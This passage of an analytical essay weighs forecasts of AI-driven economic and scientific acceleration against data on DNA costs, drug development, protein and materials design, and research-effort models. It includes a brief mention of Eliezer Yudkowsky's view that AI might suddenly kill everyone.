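Karnofsky's case that the present is unusual doesn't depend on ancient data either. He argues that 2% growth can't last another 8,200 years, because output would multiply by about 3 × 10⁷⁰ and the galaxy has fewer than about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth at today's rate can therefore last only a few thousand more years, and because human history is already some 300,000 years long, anyone alive during such growth lives in a rare period.

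That still gives no reason to expect a change this century, or to expect acceleration rather than a slowdown. At 30% a year the economy would reach the same limit in about 620 years, and at 0.2% in about 81,000. If population levels off and Jones's equation is right, growth will fall almost to zero long before the number of atoms limits it.

### The slowest task

The most serious economic objection to explosive growth is that AI will be very capable but still unable to do everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this objection in a 2017 model in which output requires many tasks, and the ones that are hard to improve limit how fast output can grow.

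A simplified case shows how much such a bottleneck matters. Suppose every product requires 100 tasks, each taking a worker one hour. Machines then become able to do some of the tasks instantly and at no cost, and all the workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks done by machines | Largest possible rise in output | Time to get there at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2-fold | 2.6 years |
| 90 | 10-fold | 8.8 years |
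| 99 | 100-fold | 17.6 years |
| 100 | No limit from labour | |

A bottleneck of this kind caps output without limiting how quickly output reaches the cap. AI that could do 90 of the 100 tasks would leave the other ten to people and could still produce nearly nine years of explosive growth. Aghion and his co-authors reached a similar result. In their model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and sustaining the faster growth requires continued automation.

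However, two assumptions in the table favor AI: the machines cost nothing to run, and workers change jobs at once. If accountants can't become nurses, and nursing is a task that machines can't do, automating accountancy adds nothing to output in this example. Workers would probably need years to retrain, and in that case growth depends more on how quickly people can change jobs than on what AI can do.

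The example also suggests why earlier automation didn't make growth accelerate. For automation alone to raise output by 30% a year, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by 23% every year, compared with only 2% a year for 2% growth. Davidson likewise argues that to accelerate growth, AI would need to automate work far faster than machines did in the last century, and that we can infer little about the effects of fast automation from steady growth during slow automation.

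Davidson lists regulation, the mining and transport of materials, and experiments that take a fixed amount of time as bottlenecks that could remain even if AI could perform every task. He replies that there would be huge incentives to remove them, that it would be enough for a single country to do so, and that large economies have already grown by 10% a year when catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth supports his case less than it seems to, because a country that is catching up can copy existing technology. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than a half, but added that he had spent very little time on the question.

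In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They considered such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unjustified, mainly because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI, how severe the physical bottlenecks will be or how fast automation will proceed.

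Forecasts still differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios with a historical trend of 2.07% growth a year. In the fastest, growth climbs steadily to 18% a year by 2045, which would make the world economy nearly seven times its 2025 size, compared with one and a half times on the old trend. Two others add only 7% or 1.25% to output over ten years. Another is based on the view of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to look fairly ordinary until AI suddenly kills everyone, so there would be no warning in economic statistics. If he is wrong, the fastest scenario should be easy to tell from the slow ones within a few years, because its growth would reach about 6% by 2030.

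## 1990 to 2026: did the making of new substances come first?

Thirty-five years of laboratory results now bear on the ordering claim, that the synthesis of new substances would come first. Designing and producing new substances became enormously cheaper, and part of the drop came before AI played much of a role in either. But proving that the substances work did not become cheaper, and for drugs it became more expensive.

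### Reading and writing DNA

Drexler's 1981 path began with proteins made from synthetic genes, so the price of DNA gives some idea of how quickly that first step became practical. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes figures from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, which has tracked the cost of reading DNA since 2001. In these figures, the cost of reading one human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in May 2022. It fell 190,000-fold, halving every 14 months. Halving every two years would have reduced it about 1,300-fold over the same period.

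The cost of sequencing a genome fell unevenly. During 2008 it dropped from about $3 million to under $1 million, because the laboratories in the survey switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. By late 2015 it was less than $1,500, and it then took more than six years to fall to about a third of that. NHGRI's figures leave out the cost of analysing the data, and since 2008 they have been for genomes read using a finished genome as a guide, which is easier than working without one.

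Progress in writing DNA, or building a chosen sequence from chemicals, has been less spectacular. Robert Carlson (2022), in *DNA synthesis cost data*, lists prices that he collected mostly by phoning people in the industry. The last column of the table gives the implied price of a gene of 1,000 bases, the chemical letters of DNA.

| Year | Short strands, $ per base | Complete genes, $ per base | A gene of 1,000 bases |
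|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.15 | 4.00 | $4,000 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1.00 | $1,000 |
| 2009 | 0.08 | 0.39 | $390 |
| 2012 | 0.06 | 0.20 | $200 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 | $20 |

Genes became 200 times cheaper in 14 years, while the short strands from which companies assembled them became only three times cheaper. By 2017 a finished gene cost less per base than the strands. The likely reason, according to Carlson's update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), is that genes can now be assembled from strands grown in tiny volumes on a chip. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, puts synthesis at €0.10 to €0.30 per base, several times Carlson's figure for 2017. Prices vary with the supplier and the difficulty of the sequence, and Carlson warns that some suppliers have sold below cost.

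Carlson also points out a difference between DNA and transistors that matters for any argument from falling prices. Better computers needed more transistors, so cheaper transistors sold in ever larger numbers, whereas a biologist needs a final gene only once because cells will copy it. Demand for synthetic DNA grew only about as fast as its price fell, so the industry's revenue hardly rose in a decade, and many of the companies went bankrupt or were absorbed by larger ones. Sales of synthetic DNA didn't fund further price cuts the way chip sales had funded better chips.

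### Cheaper compounds, dearer drugs

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported a much starker mismatch in drug research. New methods had raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein had become about ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

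*Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, uses the rising cost of new drugs to argue against Kurzweil. Jones extends the trend to 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the world's entire output, and calls the result ludicrous. Kurzweil expected exponential gains in medicine, among other fields, but sixty years of data showed an exponential decline.

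The 2012 paper proposes four causes. New drugs have to beat old ones that still work and are now cheap, which the paper calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators tighten their rules after each safety scandal and seldom relax them. Companies with very profitable products tended to add people and projects without much attention to the return. And the industry came to depend on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which predicted what helps patients less well than its supporters had assumed.

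Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, later linked two of these causes. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. For diseases where laboratory tests predicted well what would work in people, such as bacterial infections and high blood pressure, companies found good drugs. Once the patents expired, further research was no longer profitable. Companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the tests predict badly. They therefore stopped using the useful tests because those tests had already led to good drugs, and kept using the bad ones.

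A simplified calculation shows why that could cancel an 800-fold gain in chemistry. Suppose the true benefits of a set of compounds follow a bell curve, and let r be the correlation between a compound's laboratory score and its true benefit. A company tests n compounds in the laboratory and tries the top scorer in patients. The expected benefit is r times the expected value of the best of n random draws from the curve.

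| Compounds tested | Poor test (r = 0.2) | Fair test (r = 0.4) | Good test (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 2.92 |

The benefits are in standard deviations above the average compound. A company that screens a million compounds with the poor test does slightly worse than one that screens a hundred with the fair test. Better chemistry gives a company more compounds to screen, which moves it down the table and helps only a little. Moving right, to a better test, requires better biology.

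The trend broke around 2010. Approvals had run at 20 to 30 a year and have roughly doubled since, though each new drug suits fewer patients. Scannell attributes the recovery partly to rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build laboratory models that predict well. That fits the theory, but it isn't a clean test, because regulators often accept smaller trials for rare diseases.

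### Proteins

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape from its sequence, which Drexler had proposed to avoid. Every two years a contest called CASP gives entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes other scientists have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers treat anything above about 90 as comparable with a measurement. The network had learned from a public archive of some 170,000 structures that biologists had built over five decades. It also compared related proteins, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch. By July 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

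Drexler had been right that design could come before prediction. Chemists had designed alpha-4 by 1988, and in 2003 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington made Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold unknown in nature. But such designs took experts a lot of work, and most attempts failed. In 2023 the same laboratory published RFdiffusion, which starts from a random arrangement and removes the noise step by step until a plausible protein remains, much as an image generator produces a picture. About 19% of the tested designs bound their intended target, roughly a hundred times the earlier rate. The researchers had built the program by retraining a network that predicts protein structures. Drexler's shortcut was enough for the first designs, but routine design had to wait for progress on prediction.

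Producing a designed protein is usually the easy part, since bacteria can make it from a synthetic gene. South Korea's approval of the Covid vaccine SKYCovione in June 2022 proved that one can be useful in people. The vaccine's core is a particle that University of Washington researchers designed with older, physics-based software and published in 2016. In a trial with about 4,000 adults, it produced roughly three times as many neutralising antibodies as AstraZeneca's vaccine. Six years from design to approval is quick for medicine, but the last two fell in a pandemic, when the work had unusual funding and urgency.

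### Materials

Google DeepMind's GNoME, the equivalent of AlphaFold for solids, appeared in November 2023. It predicted 2.2 million crystal structures that earlier calculations would have counted as stable, meaning they would not release energy by breaking up into other compounds. About 380,000 still counted as stable after the predictions were compared with one another, whereas about 48,000 stable crystals were known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the method works.

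It is weaker evidence that the list is useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were small variations on known materials, and many contained radioactive elements too scarce to build anything with. A stability calculation also doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would work well in a battery.

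On the same day as the GNoME paper, *Nature* published results from the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software trained on the scientific literature helped choose the recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray patterns of the products, and when a recipe failed, the software proposed another. The paper reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and it presented them all as new.

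Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues disputed this in *PRX Energy* in 2024, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also identified a mistake that affected about two-thirds of the successes. The predictions put each kind of metal atom in its own place in the crystal, but in many real compounds two metals share the same places at random. The robots had probably made these disordered compounds, which were already known, rather than the new ordered ones that had been predicted. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, stood by the work. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

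The critics have the stronger case on novelty, which depends on what the experiment produced and not on its purpose. Ceder's answer still has some force, because the robots did make dozens of compounds in under three weeks with little human help. The failure came in the next step, identifying what they had made.

A narrower project got further. In January 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that they had screened 32 million candidate battery materials and narrowed them to 18. Chemists then made one that replaced up to 70% of the usual lithium with sodium, and showed that it worked in a small prototype. Although the project had a use in view from the start, it ended with a laboratory battery rather than a product.

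### Drugs in patients

The fullest test of AI in medicine so far is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to block, TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. Insilico's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives three to five years as typical.

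After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, the company ran a phase 2a trial in China, with results published in June 2025. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for twelve weeks, on top of their usual medicines, so each group had about 18 people. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could force out in one breath, which normally declines as the disease advances. It rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

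*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest gain that matters to a patient at about 80 millilitres, but the groups were too small to measure the drug's effect precisely. The 95% interval for the highest dose ran from a gain of 10.9 millilitres to a gain of 185.9. For the placebo group, it ran from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6, according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. Combining the two gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with an interval of very roughly −11 to 248. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that the drug did nothing. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and the investigators asked for longer trials with more patients.

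Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in such a trial. The trial will follow about 320 people for a year at 47 centres in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

Insilico spent 18 months on design and chose its candidate early in 2021, so by October 2029 the whole programme will have taken a little over ten years. If design had taken the usual three to five years, the total would have been about 12 to 14. By this estimate, AI cut the total by between an eighth and a quarter, although it made the design step two or three times faster. Speeding up design further could save at most another 18 months.

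The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein (Chu, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

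It is doubtful whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used a mixture of physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein that others had already identified. Nimbus's head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Under a strict definition that excludes zasocitinib, no AI-designed drug has yet succeeded in phase 3. When AIAIAI.FYI last checked, in November 2026, it found no AI drug with full FDA approval under any definition.

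There have been prominent failures too. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified with AI, that never got beyond an early trial. Success rates across many drugs are more informative than single cases.

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules, to December 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | No record yet |
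| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years | 75% | Same as similar companies' drugs | Too few to judge |
| All drugs, by the FDA's rule of thumb | 70% | 33% | 25–30% |

The first row comes from an analysis by Boston Consulting Group. ProMarket, an online economics magazine, compares the phase 1 result with a historical norm of about half, which makes the advantage look much larger than a comparison with the FDA's 70% does. If the true success rate were 70%, chance would produce 21 or more successes in 24 about one time in 25. The phase 2 figure is based on ten drugs and is consistent with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. Roland (2026) supplies the second row in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* and cautions that this sample is also small.

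Both analyses nevertheless show the same pattern, which Scannell's account would predict. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which is a matter of chemistry. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target protein helps the patient. Most of the programmes in Roland's sample used AI to design a molecule against a known target, so there was little reason to expect them to do better in phase 2. Scannell expected AI to be useful in drug chemistry but to have a modest near-term effect on the industry, because biologists lack good data on the diseases that still need drugs.

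The industry as a whole hasn't got faster. Roland reports that total development times lengthened in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow recruitment, and companies left longer gaps between them.

Even in an emergency, proving that Moderna's Covid vaccine worked took far longer than designing it. Moderna settled the vaccine's sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and the FDA authorised it on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation. The trial could finish that quickly only because Covid was spreading so fast that enough of the 30,000 participants soon caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. Trials of drugs for pulmonary fibrosis lack this advantage because patients' lungs decline over years.

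AI's quickest success in medicine involved no new substance. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to propose baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill, as a treatment for Covid. The FDA authorised that use in November 2020 and fully approved it in 2022. Doctors already knew the drug's risks, and trials could be short because patients with Covid recover or get worse within weeks. According to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, new uses for existing drugs dominated the AI-discovered candidates in trials up to 2020.

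### Automated laboratories

Laboratories run partly by AI systems have begun to speed up production and the experiments that improve it. In July 2025, chemists at North Carolina State University described one that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a stream of liquid. Earlier versions mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to settle and measured the product. The new one varies the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time.

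In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in making protein in a broth of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reactions, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. People still loaded the chemicals and supervised the work, and the experiment tested only one protein, a glowing one that laboratories often use as a test.

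In both projects, instruments could test the product within seconds or hours, so speeding up the cycle also sped up learning. The same equipment would do little to speed up work on rentosertib, because the next result depends on what happens to 320 people over a year.

### The dates side by side

The table gives the dates at which designed proteins, predicted materials and AI-assisted medicines reached each stage.

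| Stage | Protein | Material | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | By 1988; a new fold in 2003; routine from about 2023 | 2023, by the hundred thousand | 2020 (zasocitinib); 2021 (rentosertib) |
| Production | Same years, in bacteria | 2023, disputed; 2024, a battery material | Same years, by ordinary chemistry |
| Proof of use | 2022, a vaccine | 2024, one prototype battery | Phase 3 success by 2026; no FDA approval by November 2026 |

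AI meanwhile became capable at programming and mathematics. By October 2026 it wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt. *Live Science* reported that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on 8 September 2026. The next day, Insilico announced that the first patient in its phase 3 trial had taken a pill designed more than five years earlier.

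These dates give the ordering claim some support. Designed proteins existed decades before useful AI programmers, and a vaccine based on one was in use by 2022. AlphaFold, arguably the first great scientific success of modern AI, dealt with substances and came years before the results in mathematics. If the claim is only that some new substances would come early, it is correct, but that was never in doubt because chemists had been making new drugs since the nineteenth century.

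The more interesting version is that people would be able to make substances to order, and that this would make the other advances possible. Nobody can yet order a drug for a chosen disease, or a material with chosen properties, and expect it to work. Engineers trained today's AI models on silicon chips, so the new synthesis did not make AI possible either, although Kurzweil had expected it to. AI contributed more to the design of proteins than the new synthesis contributed to AI.

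Chips are the best objection to that verdict, because chemistry did contribute to them. In 2007, for example, Intel began using a hafnium compound as an insulator in its transistors because the old silicon dioxide layer had become only about five atoms thick and leaked current. Without such new materials, computing would have improved more slowly and AI would have come later. But chip makers found them one at a time through ordinary research, without the general powers of synthesis that the ordering claim is about.

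### Thinking first and atoms last

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar proposed nearly the opposite order in 2025. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, they argue that AI will automate thinking before physical work, because thinking tasks have more recorded data, avoid the complications of the physical world and, in important fields such as AI research, are less varied. They expect physical production to change in three stages after that:

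1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and advising each person in real time. Better workers, better-run firms and a shift of office staff into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Very small machines build almost any structure atom by atom, which is Drexler's assembler in all but name.

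The speed of the second stage depends on how quickly robots could double. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a doubling would take about one year once AI does all the thinking. One of their methods starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (These figures appear in the essay as billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output went into copying the factories, they would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve the time. This calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that would also have to grow, so one year looks optimistic.

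Davidson and Hadshar then expect robots to become cheaper as factories build more of them, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in number. If it doubles after every three, which matches the figures for the whole economy, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each, so that infinitely many fit into six years. This is hyperbolic growth again, and like the earlier curves it has to fail before its singularity date. They accept that the Earth can hold only so many robots, but they calculate that doubling times would fall below a day before robots reached that limit. They base a more cautious bound on living things, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Drexler calculated a doubling time of less than three hours for an assembler system.

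Events so far fit the beginning of this order. AI has taken over a good deal of programming and solved famous problems in mathematics, while people still do most laboratory work and building. Atom-by-atom manufacture is still far off. The later stages haven't happened, so they remain unconfirmed.

The case for the sequence is also stronger at the start than at the end. Directing workers needs only the thinking, while robot factories also need good robots. The first stage's requirements are largely a subset of the second's, so the first should come earlier. Robot factories and atom-scale machines aren't related in this way. Forethought puts nanotechnology last because smaller machines can copy themselves faster, so builders will turn to them once larger ones reach their limits. That is a reason to want nanotechnology eventually, but it doesn't show that robot factories have to come first.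 Davidson and Hadshar themselves mention that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion. Drexler's route through proteins is one way this could happen, and protein design is the part of his path where AI has helped most.

Medicine doesn't fit neatly into either order. Choosing which protein to block in Alzheimer's disease is thinking work, but AI has made little progress on it because the data are poor and each guess takes years to check. If the number of robots did double every year, it would grow about a thousandfold during one ten-year trial of a preventive drug.

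The dates suggest a different rule, that AI advances soonest where it has many worked examples and new answers are quick to check. AlphaFold had an archive of protein structures to learn from and a contest with known answers to test it. Programmers can test code by running it, and software can check a formal proof line by line. Checking a GNoME crystal takes longer because somebody has to make it and then identify it correctly, and a medicine has to go through years of trials. The rule explains why protein structure predictions came early and cures did not, although both concern substances. But it is based on only a handful of fields, and nobody used it to predict the dates in advance.

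## 2024 to 2026: the claim that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade

In the autumn of 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems within days, while new drugs still needed years of trials. Two recent forecasts of time compression, one about biology and the other about technology as a whole, depend on how much AI can also speed up slower work. Each forecast covers a period that begins when AI reaches a certain level of ability, whatever the date, and neither period has clearly begun.

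### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would happen in 5 to 10 years. That period would begin once there is what he calls powerful AI, a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In a follow-up essay, quoted by skybrian in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated that powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

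Amodei compares research to an air force. Hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes, and he asks what research would run out of if intelligence were abundant. He lists five limits:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
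- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what researchers can do and how quickly people adopt the results.
- Physical laws are absolute. Erasing one bit of information, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy.

He expects AI to find ways around all but the last of these over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

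He bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on the history of biology. By his count, more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering cells. A small number of people make these discoveries, often several each. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He infers that researchers who are better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of similar discoveries.

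That inference is weaker than it looks. CRISPR seems like a missed chance because we now know how useful it turned out to be. In 1990 it was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and a cleverer researcher might have picked it out at once or had to test hundreds of others first. The repeated success of a few people may also be partly due to well-funded laboratories.

Amodei has a good reason for stopping at a tenfold speedup. A treatment that needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before, will take five years however many researchers work on it, but a thousand such projects could run at the same time. He is therefore open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

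Some of his specific predictions would require more than a century of progress in a decade. Death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, and he thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At that rate, a century of progress would reduce them by 87%, and a 95% reduction would take 148 years. He also allows about a year to develop a new drug from start to finish, arguing that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib alone is due to take three years.

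*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, arguing that human failings and existing laws and institutions limit it more than he thinks.

### Counting researchers

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse made the broader claim in 2025, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their calculation starts from the growth of research effort:

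1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. The computing power used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods make each unit of it about three times as effective. Effective training therefore grows more than tenfold a year.
3. Developers could use that whole gain to make models of a given ability cheaper to run, so the same hardware could run ten times as many.
4. The hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of AI researchers of a given ability could therefore grow 25-fold a year.

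The third step is the most doubtful. A note in the paper gives a reason to expect that a tenfold gain in training would make models only about three times cheaper to run. The number of AI researchers would then grow about eightfold a year. The cost of matching a leading model of late 2022 fell about 500-fold in less than three years, which supports the higher figure. Both rates are much higher than the argument requires.

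Forethought describes AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, AI effort grows about 82 times faster, since it doubles every eleven weeks and human effort doubles every 18 years.

The decade in question starts at parity, when AI adds as much to research as a doubling of the number of human researchers would. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity likely within two decades. To get from effort to technology, they use a formula from growth economics:

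A′/A = αS^λ / A^β.

Here A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues, because each advance makes the next one harder. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Over a century, that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5.

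To fit the century into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. Research effort must first jump by a factor of 21.5, or 10^(1/0.75), to reach that rate, then grow by 40% a year to hold it. The total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead, it has to roughly double every year.

The next table applies the formula to several growth rates, assuming that total effort doubles at parity. The last column uses a version of the formula from another of their notes, in which equipment and physical labour make up 30% of the research input. It assumes that the amount of equipment and physical labour stays fixed for the whole decade.

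| Growth in research effort per year | Increase over the decade | Years of progress in the decade | With equipment and physical labour fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 58-fold | 50 | 30 |
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 100 | 55 |
| 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 300 | 180 |
| 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | 680 | 440 |

The 5-fold row is Forethought's conservative scenario, in which power shortages have stopped training runs from growing. In the third column, each extra tenfold increase in effort adds only about 55 years of progress, so the conclusion holds even with very large errors in the estimated growth of AI effort. Stronger objections would challenge the formula itself or the assumption that AI researchers can replace human ones.

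MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable formula in a footnote. Researchers may run out of tasks to do in parallel as their numbers grow, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6% by the end of the decade. Growth averages about 10.6% a year over the decade, which amounts to 70 years of progress, and this calculation does not account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this formula "the case no longer seems clear".

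### The tenth that keeps its pace

Even in the table's last column, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which is impossible when one step has to wait for another.

Suppose a line of research would take a century without AI. Ninety of those years go into thinking and design, and ten into waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover or instruments to collect data. If AI makes the thinking and design ten times faster, the research takes 19 years. If it makes them a hundred times faster, the research takes 10.9 years. Even if they took no time, the waiting would still take ten years, so AI can speed up the research at most tenfold.

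In general, if a share f of the work keeps its old pace and the rest goes s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/(f + (1 − f)/s).

| Share that keeps its old pace | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A century of progress can fit into less than a decade only if less than a tenth of the work continues at its old pace. Drug development is far from meeting this condition today because testing takes most of the time.

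One reply is that the limit applies to a single chain of steps, and many chains can run at once, as in Amodei's point about a thousand projects side by side. Parallel work produces more results per year after the first wait, but it can't shorten that wait, and it helps less when one chain needs the results of another.

Forethought adds that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. The arithmetic is right, because the average speed-up would be 10.5 if half of all research went twenty times faster and the other half didn't change. But most people wouldn't call it a century of progress if medicine hadn't advanced. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that economic productivity doesn't simply follow this average, because a sector that becomes very efficient can shrink as a share of the economy.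 American farming, for example, once employed much of the workforce and now produces less than 1% of output.

Their best reply is that abundant thinking can shrink the slow share of research. A laboratory could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing a single set of experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and get more out of old data. AlphaFold is a good precedent, but it learned from a large archive of measured protein structures, and in fields without such an archive, someone has to make the measurements first.

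### Longer tasks

The clearest evidence of speed comes from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Skilled programmers and other specialists complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and AI models then attempt the same ones. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. The models themselves usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

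METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5's at over five hours in November 2025. The update expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
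| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either set, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models, which suggests faster-than-exponential growth. But part of the acceleration may come from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

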